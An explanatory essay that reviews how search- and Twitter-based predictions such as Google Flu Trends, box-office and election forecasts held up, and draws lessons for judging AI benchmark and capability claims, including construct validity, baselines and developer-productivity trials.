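# How predictions from social media and search data held up, and what this means for judging AI capability claims

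## What was predicted from searches and tweets

Between 2008 and 2013, researchers at technology companies and universities reported that they could use search queries and public Twitter posts to track influenza, forecast film revenues and election results, and predict the direction of the stock market. Newspapers and broadcasters repeated these claims widely. Later work overturned some of them and scaled back others. The episode is useful to anyone judging headlines about artificial intelligence (AI), because those headlines also tend to rest on a score, and enough time has passed to know how the earlier scores held up.

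### The claims in order

The first of these predictions were about influenza. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, collects weekly reports from doctors on the share of visits in which a patient has flu-like symptoms, and publishes them one to two weeks later. In October 2008, *Using Internet Searches for Influenza Surveillance* (Polgreen, Chen and colleagues, 2008) related flu searches on Yahoo to laboratory-confirmed cases. Its model predicted rises in cases one to three weeks ahead, according to CIDRAP News' *Google uses search data to estimate US flu activity* (2008). Two weeks after the paper appeared, Google's philanthropic arm opened Google Flu Trends, a public website with daily estimates of flu activity.

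To build the model behind the site, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, took the 50 million most common search queries in the United States and tested how well each one's weekly frequency matched the CDC's figures in nine regions. They kept the 45 queries that together gave the best match, then fitted a single equation to 128 weeks of data from each region. The correlation with the CDC's figures averaged 0.90 on those weeks and 0.97 on 42 later weeks that the team had kept out of all the earlier steps. During the 2007–08 season Google also sent the CDC weekly estimates from preliminary versions of the model, so part of the evidence came from a prospective test, in which the prediction is recorded before anyone knows the outcome. This work was more careful than much of what followed.

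Asur and Huberman (2010), in *Predicting the Future With Social Media*, counted the tweets per hour that mentioned each of 24 films in the week before release. *Transylmania* drew 2.75 tweets an hour and opened to $263,941, while *Twilight: New Moon* drew 1,365.8 and opened to $142 million. An equation that predicted opening revenue from seven daily tweet rates and the number of cinemas showing the film reached an adjusted R² of 0.973. R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that an equation accounts for, and the adjustment penalises equations with many variables. An equation that used the same cinema counts with prices from the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money market in films, reached 0.965. Asur and Huberman concluded that their method could extend to other topics, including election outcomes.

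After Germany's federal election of September 2009, Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues (2010) published *Predicting Elections with Twitter*, which examined 104,003 tweets from the weeks before the vote. The parties' shares of party mentions differed from their shares of the vote by an average of 1.65 percentage points, which the researchers described as close to the accuracy of the polls.

In October 2010, Bollen, Mao and Zeng published *Twitter mood predicts the stock market*, which scored almost ten million tweets from 2008 on six dimensions of mood. When they added one dimension, "Calm", to the previous three days' values of the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies' shares, their model correctly predicted the index's daily rise or fall 87.6% of the time according to the abstract, or 86.7% according to the results table, in a test covering 15 trading days. Paul Hawtin,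 a London trader, hired Bollen as a consultant to a hedge fund that would trade on the method. Kelly, in *Can Twitter predict the stock market*, reported that Hawtin planned to start with £25 million and was confident of returns of 15 to 20%.

The last of these studies, like the German one, was about elections. DiGrazia, McKelvey and colleagues' *More Tweets, More Votes* (2013), presented in August 2013 by a group that again included Bollen, used a random sample of more than 3.5 billion tweets. Candidates' share of tweets correlated with their share of the vote in the 2010 and 2012 US House races, and according to *Study finds more tweets means more votes for political candidates* (2013), it made no difference whether the tweets were friendly or hostile.

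### Why people believed them

Social media data appealed to researchers partly because they were abundant, mostly free, and available as soon as people produced them, according to Kurka, Godoy and Von Zuben (2016) in *Online Social Network Analysis*. Twitter became the most studied network largely because most of its content was public and easy for programmers to download. Older methods looked slow and expensive by comparison. Yu and Kak (2012), in *A Survey of Prediction Using Social Media*, write that a telephone poll could cost tens of thousands of dollars.

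The claims also had believable mechanisms. People with a fever look up remedies, and people who talk about a film before it opens are likely to see it. Yu and Kak attached conditions, including that the people posting should resemble the people whose behaviour is being predicted, and that people should discuss the subject honestly in public. It was doubtful whether Twitter's users met the first condition even for films, and *Why Watching Movie Tweets Won't Tell the Whole Story* (2012) examined that question.

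The film study used millions of tweets but predicted only 24 opening weekends, and the German study covered one election. A reader impressed by the amount of data could easily miss how few outcomes there were to predict.

Each success also made the next one easier to believe. Bollen and colleagues cited the film study as a "ground-breaking demonstration" when they introduced their own work on share prices. But results on films varied widely. The review *Using Social Media to Predict the Future* (2017) reports an R² of only 0.29 for a study of blog posts, compared with 0.97 for Asur and Huberman's study.

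The press then spread the results and changed what they meant. According to Kelly, the stock market paper drew 70,000 hits within days. *Shy of the Character Limit* (Lachanski and Pav, 2017) lists a dozen outlets that covered it, including *Wired* and the *Daily Mail*. In an interview about the House study carried by WFAE (2013), the radio host Robert Siegel asked whether the political poll was "a 20th century dinosaur lumbering toward extinction". Some coverage was skeptical, such as Roll Call's *Twitter Can't Yet Predict Elections* (2013), which implied that people who believed the results were gullible.

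The change of meaning is easiest to see in the film study. The Next Web's *Researchers prove that Twitter can predict, "with astonishing accuracy"* (2010) reported an R² of 0.973 as 97.3% accuracy. R² here depends on errors in dollars, so the few very large films dominate it, and an equation can have a high R² and still be useless for small films. An error of $3 million hardly matters for *New Moon*, but it is more than eleven times what *Transylmania* earned in its opening weekend. Techdirt's *Twitter Could Be A Good Predictor Of Box Office Sales* also repeated the 97.3% as accuracy, but its writer found the figure suspiciously high, went back to the paper, and noticed that some of the predictive power came from the cinema counts. The Week's *Can Twitter predict the stock market* made the opposite mistake, describing the share of days called correctly as an "87 percent correlation".

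### The basic concepts, in one invented example

Suppose a town clinic publishes its weekly number of hay fever patients two weeks late. An analyst uses data from eight past weeks to check whether local searches for "itchy eyes" could provide an earlier estimate. The first four weeks had about one patient for every five searches, so the analyst tests that ratio on the other four.

| Week | Searches | Rule's estimate | Actual patients | Latest published figure |
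|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 22 | – |
| 2 | 150 | 30 | 29 | – |
| 3 | 200 | 40 | 41 | 22 |
| 4 | 250 | 50 | 49 | 29 |
| 5 | 300 | 60 | 50 | 41 |
| 6 | 350 | 70 | 56 | 49 |
| 7 | 300 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 8 | 250 | 50 | 44 | 56 |

The analyst built the rule from weeks 1 to 4, the training data. Weeks 5 to 8 are the test data. On the training data, the rule's estimates are off by 1.25 patients on average. This average, which ignores whether each estimate was too high or too low, is the mean absolute error. It is an in-sample result because it comes from the weeks used to build the rule. On the test data, which were not used to build the rule, the out-of-sample error is 10 patients. Perhaps a television programme in week 5 led healthy people to search, but whatever the cause, the in-sample error did not indicate that the rule would be less accurate in later weeks.

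Whether an error of 10 is good depends on the baseline, the simplest method that a new one must beat for its result to mean anything. The obvious baseline here is to repeat the clinic's latest published figure. Over weeks 5 to 8 that misses by 7 patients on average, so the analyst would have done better to ignore the searches.

Correlation measures how closely two series rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the test weeks, the correlation between the rule's estimates and the actual numbers is exactly 1, yet the estimates are too high every week. Predictions can therefore be poor even when the correlation is perfect, which matters when correlation is the only figure reported.

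The rule produces a nowcast, an estimate of a present quantity whose official figure has not yet come out. A forecast estimates a future quantity, such as the week 10 number in week 8. Flu Trends produced nowcasts, although much of the coverage called them predictions, while the film and stock market studies aimed to forecast. If the town invited other analysts to try their own methods on the same weeks and scored them by mean absolute error, it would have something close to a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that AI researchers use to compare AI systems.

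### What an AI capability claim has in common with these

A capability claim is a public statement that an AI system can do some kind of task, usually backed by a score, a comparison with people or a demonstration. For example, a developer might announce that its model answered 92% of the questions in a set of past medical exams, where doctors average 80%, and the headline might be that the model diagnoses better than doctors. The score may be correct, but the examiners chose which facts to include and made sure that each question had an answer, whereas a doctor seeing a patient has to find the relevant facts and may not reach a definite answer.

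The earlier claims have the same structure. They treat a number obtained on past or prepared cases as a measure of ability in new ones. Results for 24 films were generalized to the box office as a whole, and results for 15 days in December 2008 were generalized to the stock market. Generalizing is reasonable in itself, since all evidence about an ability comes from cases already seen, but it needs an argument, which headlines usually leave out.

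People who doubt a claim about an AI system can often put a thousand new questions to it the same day, if they have access to it, but nobody can rerun the 2009 German election to test a prediction method based on tweets. Doubts about AI claims can therefore be easier to settle, at least while the developer keeps the same version available, and the comparison with tweets and searches may be too harsh on AI.

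### Three ways for a claim to come out of scrutiny

"It failed to hold up" can mean several things, and they call for different conclusions.

Lachanski and Pav re-examined the period that Bollen and colleagues had studied, using a set of tweets that included 90% of the original data, and found no effect of mood on share prices. The hedge fund had closed years earlier, after operating for less than a year. When other researchers cannot reproduce a result, the published number is no longer evidence about the claimed ability, although the ability might still exist.

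Sometimes a result holds for its original cases but not for new ones. Flu Trends is mostly an example of this. Outsiders could never repeat the original fit exactly, because Google withheld the search terms for fear that publishing them would change how people searched. The model did track a flu season that was not used to build it, but in later seasons its estimates were far above the CDC's figures. The German tweet count also did poorly as a general method. Yu and Kak report that similar methods on other data had an average error of 17.1% when they used tweet volume alone. In *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2011) traced even the original match with the election result to arbitrary choices in the study.

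A result can extend to new cases and still mean less than people said, which is easy to overlook. The link between tweets and votes in House races appeared in 2010 and again in 2012. But Gelman (2013), in *The Tweets-Votes Curve*, pointed out that most congressional elections are predictable anyway. Incumbents won 84.5% of the races in 2010, by Yu and Kak's figures, so a forecaster could name most of the winners without reading any tweets. This kind of result may well be the most important one to watch for in AI, since a system can pass every retest of a benchmark and still not do the job that the benchmark's name suggests.

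A claim can have more than one of these outcomes, and no single check detects them all. The checks below start with those that require only the announcement and end with the one that takes the most patience.

1. State exactly what the claim is: which task, which cases, which score.
2. Compare the score with that of the simplest method, as critics eventually did with Google Flu Trends.
3. Find the choices that the researchers made after they knew the result, which is where the election studies were weakest.
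4. Count the test cases, and the attempts behind the published one. The stock market study is the example here.
5. Look for answers that leaked into the system before the test.
6. Check whether the measure has changed since, or whether someone has gamed it.
7. Test the system on outcomes that nobody knew when it made its predictions.

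## State exactly what is claimed

In April 2010 the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2010) reported that Twitter could predict the success of a film better than any other measure. Nobody could check that claim as it stood, because Twitter is a website and not a forecasting method, success can mean several things, and "any other measure" includes methods that nobody had tried. To check such a headline, a reader has to find out which system did what task, on which cases, against what competition, at what cost and with how much human help. Most of these answers were in the paper behind the film headline.

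| Part of the claim | Headline | What Asur and Huberman did |
|---|---|---|
| System | Twitter | An equation using seven daily tweet rates and the number of cinemas |
| Task | Predict success | Estimate revenue on the opening weekend |
| Cases | Films | 24 films in wide release, November 2009 to February 2010 |
| Competition | Any other measure | Prices on the Hollywood Stock Exchange, and an earlier model based on news coverage |
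| Cost | – | A full week of tweets per film, so no forecast until just before release |
| Human help | – | The researchers chose the search terms and dropped films with ambiguous titles |

The details make the claim much narrower. The forecast came just before release, too late to help a studio decide whether to make the film. The researchers left out *2012* because they could not separate tweets about the film from tweets about the year. They also fitted their equation to the revenues of the same 24 films they used to report its accuracy, so "predict" meant that the equation matched past openings well.

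"Better" was based on a lead of less than 0.01 in adjusted R² over the Hollywood Stock Exchange. The news-based model had an R² of only 0.788, but on a larger set of films, as Asur and Huberman acknowledged. The cinema counts also contributed to the result. Without them, the tweet equation's fit fell from 0.973 to 0.93, and *Using Social Media to Predict the Future* describes research on films' fan pages in which cinema counts alone reached 0.68.

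### What the film studies measured

"Success" is the hardest word to define. *Twilight: New Moon* and *The Blind Side* opened on the same weekend and took $142 million and $34 million respectively. The next weekend they took $42 million and $40.1 million. *New Moon* was about four times as successful by opening-weekend revenue, but the two were about equal a week later.

This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. Researchers can add up a weekend's ticket sales, but they can't directly measure success, which is a construct, like intelligence or reasoning ability. They have to choose something they can measure and argue that it stands for the construct, because otherwise even a very precise number may describe the wrong thing.

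Tweet counts have a similar weakness, since they measure attention among people who tweet, who may differ from other filmgoers. Wong, Sen and Chiang's *Why Watching Movie Tweets Won't Tell the Whole Story* looked for such differences in opinions about 34 films. In February and March 2012, the researchers collected 12 million tweets containing words from the films' titles. Only 1.77 million contained a title in the right form, and about half of those were in another language or unrelated to the film. "Thanks for the help", for example, matched *The Help*.

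They then took tweets from people who had seen a film and compared the share of favourable ones with the share of favourable ratings on IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes, two sites where the public rates films. The tweets were more favourable than the ratings for most new releases and slightly less favourable for films nominated for Oscars. Box-office results were hard to predict from these opinions. Every film with both a high IMDb rating and a high ratio of advance enthusiasm to later approval on Twitter earned at least $50 million, but so did *Journey 2*, which was low on both. Films that were high on only one measure sometimes earned that much and sometimes did not.

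Wong and colleagues found that a favourable mood on Twitter is a poor guide to what other audiences think, though IMDb's users are not a random sample of the public. This does not refute the earlier study, because they did not test the hourly tweet rate that Asur and Huberman had used.

The two papers also show how much a score can depend on the choice of cases. Both teams trained a program to sort tweets into positive, negative and neutral. Asur and Huberman's program was right 98% of the time and Wong's 78%, but the 98% came from easy tweets. As Wong and colleagues pointed out, those tweets were about films with distinctive titles, and three human judges had agreed unanimously on each one.

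### Construct validity in AI benchmarks

Benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are often presented as measuring abilities, or constructs, such as reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two requirements that psychologists developed in the 1950s. Convergent validity means that different tests of the same ability give related results, so a model that does well on one mathematics benchmark should tend to do well on others. Discriminant validity means that tests of different abilities give less closely related results. If a mathematics benchmark ranked models exactly as a spelling test did, it would be hard to argue that it measured mathematics in particular.

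*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review led by the Oxford Internet Institute, examined how often benchmark makers deal with these questions. It started from 46,114 papers that six leading conferences published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model reduced them to 522. Twenty-nine experts read those, kept 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

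Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested because they concerned things researchers disagree about, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 28.5% used only tasks invented for testing. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. About a third (32.4%) compared models with people, 31.2% made a comparison with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

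The choice of questions can make a benchmark narrower than its name suggests. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on them would not predict how it handles larger numbers. They judged GSM8K, a widely used set of primary-school word problems, to be generally valid for school mathematics, but thought that scores had probably risen over time partly because test questions had entered models' training data. They also criticised the lack of any analysis of the models' errors, and asked for greater clarity where people take the scores as evidence about logical reasoning in general.

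These percentages describe what papers reported, and a benchmark can be good even if its makers never argued that it was. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and everything after 2024. Two reviewers who independently read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so small differences between the percentages mean little.

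Even the announcement of the review slightly changed the review's claim. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), around half of the benchmarks aimed to measure abstract ideas "without clearly defining what those terms mean". The review's figure was for ideas whose definitions are contested, and a contested term can still be clearly defined.

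### Compared with whom, and new to whom

How well a model does against people depends on which people it is compared with. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and reported its result on the bar exam, which most US lawyers must pass before they can practise. OpenAI gave the result as a percentile, the share of human candidates who scored lower. Martínez (2024) compared the same answers with a different group of candidates, and the percentile fell.

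As an invented example, suppose a score beats those of 90 out of 100 candidates retaking an exam they failed, and 60 out of 100 candidates taking it for the first time. "Better than 90% of candidates" and "better than 60% of candidates" would both be true. Neither figure shows how the score compares with those of practising lawyers, the group a reader may have in mind.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and its rank among law graduates matters little. But people still quote percentiles without naming the comparison group, and this omission is one of the easier things to check for.

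In claims of scientific discovery, the word to check is often "new". Two papers in *Nature* in 2023 reported that AI had discovered more than 2.2 million new materials and that a robotic laboratory had made 41. Checking the 41 meant identifying what the robot had produced and searching for earlier reports of it. According to the essay *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, critics found that the laboratory had misidentified most of the 41 and that the rest were already known. The essay also reports that an examination of 250 compounds from the larger collection showed it to be "mostly junk".

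That essay is a short, hostile summary of other people's work, and "junk" is not a measurement. Still, its objection to the 41 is damaging because it concerns both parts of the claim "made new materials". The 2.2 million would have been easier to defend as candidates a model had proposed for testing, since "discovered" suggests that somebody has already tested them.

### Experienced developers who felt faster

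Even when a score is sound, people can be wrong to assume that it will carry over to their work. By early 2025, AI systems did well on many programming benchmarks, and experiments had found that programmers worked faster with them. In one experiment, developers built a very simple web server 56% faster with AI. The task was self-contained, and the developers could see the automatic tests that their code had to pass.

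*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied something closer to ordinary work. The researchers are from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a group that tests AI systems. They recruited 16 developers who contributed to large open-source projects, whose code is public. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

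Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool or none, and mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. In total, the developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They reported their own working time and usually recorded their screens.

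Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Economists forecast a 39% cut, and machine learning experts forecast 38%. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it.

The recordings give some idea of why. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues also had preliminary evidence on AI agents, which work through a task without a person guiding each step. The agents often got the core of a task right but left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. A benchmark that checks only whether the code runs correctly could count such work as a success, even though a developer would still have to finish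 it.

The claim "AI slows programmers down" needs to be made as exact as any claim about what AI can do. The trial supports a narrower claim, roughly that 16 experienced developers took about 19% longer on short tasks in large projects they knew well when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. The confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the true slowdown could have been trivial. Becker and colleagues warned that people working on small new projects or in unfamiliar code might well save time, and that better models could reverse the result even for developers like those in the trial.

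The follow-up began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. In February METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. METR considered these figures unreliable because the people who expected the most from AI were avoiding the experiment. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse. Some participants also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their time hard to measure.

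METR concluded that the real saving was probably larger than its estimates and that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how large the gain is. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, and respondents put the increase in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times. Given the first trial's results, a reported speed-up is weak evidence of a real one. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of the change in value of any group in the survey.

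Asking everyone to do the same task avoids some of these difficulties. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a program for training AI models run faster. They were randomly assigned to work with either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a large gain for one generation of tools over another, but it was measured on a single task, and the comparison included no one working without AI.

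In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used differences in when 718 firms adopted AI coding tools to estimate the tools' effects. Coding productivity rose without a matching rise in software output. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, where colleagues check each other's changes. Reviews took longer, and more changes needed revision. The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore no guide to today's tools, but a claim that AI speeds up coding is still different from a claim that it leads to more finished software.

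### A launch claim, rewritten

OpenAI claimed "significant efficiency gains in real knowledge-work tasks" in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in 2026. The next sentence of the post gives the supporting figures, which a reader can use to rewrite the claim in stages.

1. *Find the competitor.* The gains are over another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and not over an office worker. The claim becomes: GPT-6 Astra is more efficient than GPT-5.6 Sol at real knowledge-work tasks.
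2. *Replace the general task with the one in the test.* The figures come from OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of how well models operate a computer. Now it reads: GPT-6 Astra is more efficient than GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0.
3. *Replace the adjective with numbers.* "More efficient" covers both a better score and a shorter time: GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.
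4. *Add how the developer got the numbers.* OpenAI took them from "latency simulations", so nobody timed the models in an office. The finished sentence is: in simulations of running time on OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.
5. *List what is still missing.* The figures do not include a price or the time that a person spends setting up each task and checking the result. With a score of 72.6%, the checking could take a while, because the user does not know in advance which parts went wrong.

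A higher score in about half the time is still impressive progress. But the rewritten claim no longer supports calling the knowledge-work tasks "real", which would require evidence from people's actual work.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models jobs that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards Epoch applies to people. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, with an average of 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports Epoch's later tests of the successors to both models and four other models. The two successors lead Epoch's general index of AI capability, but none of the six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

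## Compare with the simplest forecast: Google Flu Trends

Once a claim is exact, a reader can check whether a much simpler method would have done as well. For Google Flu Trends, the simplest method was to assume that little had changed since the latest official figure. Researchers made this kind of comparison as early as 2010 and found that Google's estimates were not much better, but newspapers did not widely report the system's errors until 2013.

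### How Google chose 45 searches

Ginsberg and colleagues used one equation with one input. For each region and week, they counted a chosen set of searches and divided by the total number of searches made there. The result, Q, is the share of searches related to flu. The equation converts it into an estimate of P, the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness:

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ × log(Q / (1 − Q))

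The constants β₀ and β₁ come from past data, and the logarithms keep the estimate between 0% and 100%.

To choose which searches to count, the researchers tested 50 million candidates in each of nine regions, which meant fitting 450 million models. A program fitted each candidate to three quarters of the weeks and measured the correlation on the remaining quarter, repeating this until each quarter had been held out once. It then ranked the candidates by average correlation. The researchers added up the top-ranked searches, tried different cut-offs, and got the best match with the top 45. They fitted the final equation to 1,152 data points, one per region for each of 128 weeks.

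All 45 searches seemed related to flu, colds or their complications, which was encouraging because the program had no medical information. But 19 of the next 55 were unrelated to flu and made up more than half of that group's search volume. They included "high school basketball" and "oscar nominations", which ranked 81st.

### Why the result was partly a winter detector

Searches for high school basketball and Oscar nominations rise and fall roughly when flu does, because Americans play high school basketball in winter and the nominations come out in January. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues called the first version of Google Flu Trends "part flu detector, part winter detector" in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014).

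With 50 million candidate searches, some will match almost any curve. A test that only one unrelated search in 10,000 passed would still let through 5,000. The 1,152 data points also carry less information than the same number of independent ones would, because neighbouring weeks resemble each other and all nine regions have winter at the same time. The 128 weeks came from only four flu seasons, so any search that peaked in each of those winters had a good chance of ranking high, whatever the reason for the peaks.

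Testing each candidate on held-out weeks removes many accidental matches, but it could not remove this kind because the held-out weeks came from the same winters. The CDC did not supply regional figures outside the flu season, so the researchers had no summer weeks to fit or test. Their final test, on 42 later weeks, covered one more ordinary season. They still published summer estimates, which they described as unvalidated.

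Even searches about illness can depend on the season. In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, Google and CDC staff (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) grouped the original searches by topic. Searches about complications of flu, including the misspelling "pnumonia", made up 42% of the search volume, while searches containing the word "flu" made up 2%.

### The missed pandemic and the overestimates

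In spring 2009 a new flu strain, H1N1 ("swine flu"), spread from Mexico to the United States. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared Google's estimates with doctors' reports. Nationally, flu-like illness reached 2.7% of doctor visits that spring, while Google's estimates peaked at 1.5%, which is normal for the time of year. In New York City, flu-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency department visits, while Google's highest estimate for New York State was 1.4%.

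People with swine flu apparently searched for different things than people with flu in earlier seasons. Cook and colleagues found fewer searches for symptoms of bronchitis and pneumonia than earlier seasons implied, while searches for "symptoms of flu" still tracked the official figures. The time of year may also have mattered, since people may describe the same illness differently in summer.

Correlation was a poor measure of how badly the model failed. For the first wave, Cook and colleagues calculated a correlation of 0.29 between the original model and the CDC's figures. Olson and colleagues found an R² of 0.91 for roughly the same wave, using slightly different dates and including two weeks of heavy news coverage that Cook and colleagues had left out. A health official could not have told from either number that the estimates for New York were about a tenth of what its hospitals were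 seeing.

Google introduced a revised model in September 2009, fitted to data that included the first months of the pandemic. It used about 160 search queries, 72% of which contained the word "flu". It tracked the autumn wave well nationally, estimating a peak of 7.1% against an official 7.7%. Google also replaced the old estimates on its website with the new model's estimates for the same weeks, so later visitors would have seen a system that seemed to have detected the spring wave.

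From August 2011, Google Flu Trends' estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. They were more than 50% too high at times in the 2011–12 season, and in 2012–13 they peaked at 10.6% of visits when the true figure was 6.1%. R² for that season was still 0.90, because the estimates rose and fell at about the right times.

*Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* (Stefansen, 2014) explained that Google had retrained the model once a year, left it unchanged during the season, and evaluated it at the end, without using the CDC's new figures as they came out. After the errors of 2012–13, Google retrained the model by the same method, and for 2014–15 it introduced a new one that used official figures during the season. Lazer called the change "great", according to *The new thing in Google Flu Trends is traditional data* (2014), but still wanted to see at least some of the search terms, which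 Google had not disclosed.

The new model ran for one season. In August 2015, Google announced in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* that it would stop maintaining the website and give its data to researchers at Columbia University, Boston Children's Hospital and the CDC. Google told MobiHealthNews that the decision did not reflect a lack of confidence in the data's accuracy (*Google Flu Trends website shuts down*).

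### Whether Google's own changes shifted the data

Lazer and colleagues suspected that changes to Google's search engine had caused much of the overestimation. In June 2011 Google reported that it had started suggesting additional searches alongside its results. In February 2012 it reported that searches for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough" now returned possible diagnoses. Someone with a cold might type in a symptom, see flu mentioned, and search for flu treatments. Flu searches would then rise without any rise in flu, and an equation with fixed constants would overestimate the number of patients.

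The timing fits, since the long run of overestimates began two months after the first announcement. Searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold also moved closely with the system's errors. But Lazer and colleagues found those searches with Google Correlate, a tool that scans a huge number of search terms for those that best match a given curve, so their evidence is open to the same doubt as the original 45 searches.

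The more common explanation was that alarming news coverage had led healthy people to search for flu. Lazer and colleagues replied that the overestimates had lasted for more than two years, and that the 2009 model had worked during earlier scares over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009. The first point is a good one, but the second is weaker because Google had fitted the 2009 model to data from both periods, so we would expect it to work during them.

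Changes to the search engine probably contributed, but the evidence is circumstantial and doesn't show how much. A proper test would compare people who saw the new suggestions with people who did not, and only Google had the data for that.

### What the official figures could do alone

A comparison that anyone could make with public data matters more for judging the system than the argument about causes. Lazer and colleagues built one model from already published CDC figures, with a seasonal adjustment, and another that combined those figures with Google's estimates. They then measured the errors of both models, and of Google's estimates alone, on weeks not used for fitting.

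| Method | Mean absolute error (percentage points of doctor visits) |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Older CDC figures | 0.311 |
| Both combined | 0.232 |

The official figures were usually about two weeks old, yet the model based on them had an error 36% lower than Google's. Even three-week-old figures did better than Google Flu Trends. Flu levels usually change slowly, so a figure from a few weeks ago is a good estimate of the present one. This makes a correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures less impressive than it looks. Ginsberg and colleagues had reported no such comparison. Lazer and colleagues point out that Goel and colleagues made one in 2010, and that its results already gave reason to doubt the system's value.

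The combined model's error was a quarter lower than that of the official figures alone, so adding Google's estimates did help. One reason is that the errors followed a pattern. If Google's estimate was too high one week, it was likely to be too high the next, and a model that includes last week's error can correct for this.

Olson and colleagues found that New York City's own monitoring of emergency departments was as fast as Google Flu Trends, with a delay of about one day, and more accurate. Google Flu Trends therefore did not fulfil the reasonable hope of Lazer and colleagues that search data would be most valuable locally, where the CDC did not have detailed figures. A baseline should include whatever people already use for the job, which in New York was much better than a two-week-old national report.

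### The one-data-point rule

*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) tested a baseline with no equation to fit. It predicts that this week's share of flu-related doctor visits will equal the most recently published share. The invented figures below, in percent of doctor visits, show how this works when official figures come out one or two weeks late.

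| Week | Official figure | Rule, one-week delay | Rule, two-week delay | Estimate from searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 2.4 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Mean absolute error | | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The rule is more accurate than the searches if the delay is one week, but less accurate if it is two. The search estimates are also too high by 0.7 to 0.9 every week. With a one-week delay, an analyst could subtract the previous week's error from each new estimate. The error over weeks 4 to 6 would then average 0.1, far lower than with either method alone.

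On data from March 2007 to August 2015, the rule had a mean absolute error of 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. Predicting no flu every week would have given an error of 1.8, according to *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, an excerpt in Behavioral Scientist from a book by Gerd Gigerenzer, who helped devise the rule.

The result depends on assumptions about what a forecaster knew and when. The CDC publishes each week's figure on the following Friday, so the rule can give an estimate for the current week only when that week is nearly over. Google updated its estimate every day. Someone who wanted a figure on a Tuesday would have had to apply the rule to older data, as in the two-week column above. The CDC also revises its figures for weeks afterwards, and the main comparison used the final versions, which nobody had at the time. With the first published versions,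 Katsikopoulos and colleagues found that the rule was still more accurate, with an error of 0.27 compared with 0.42 for Google, but the gap was smaller than in the main comparison.

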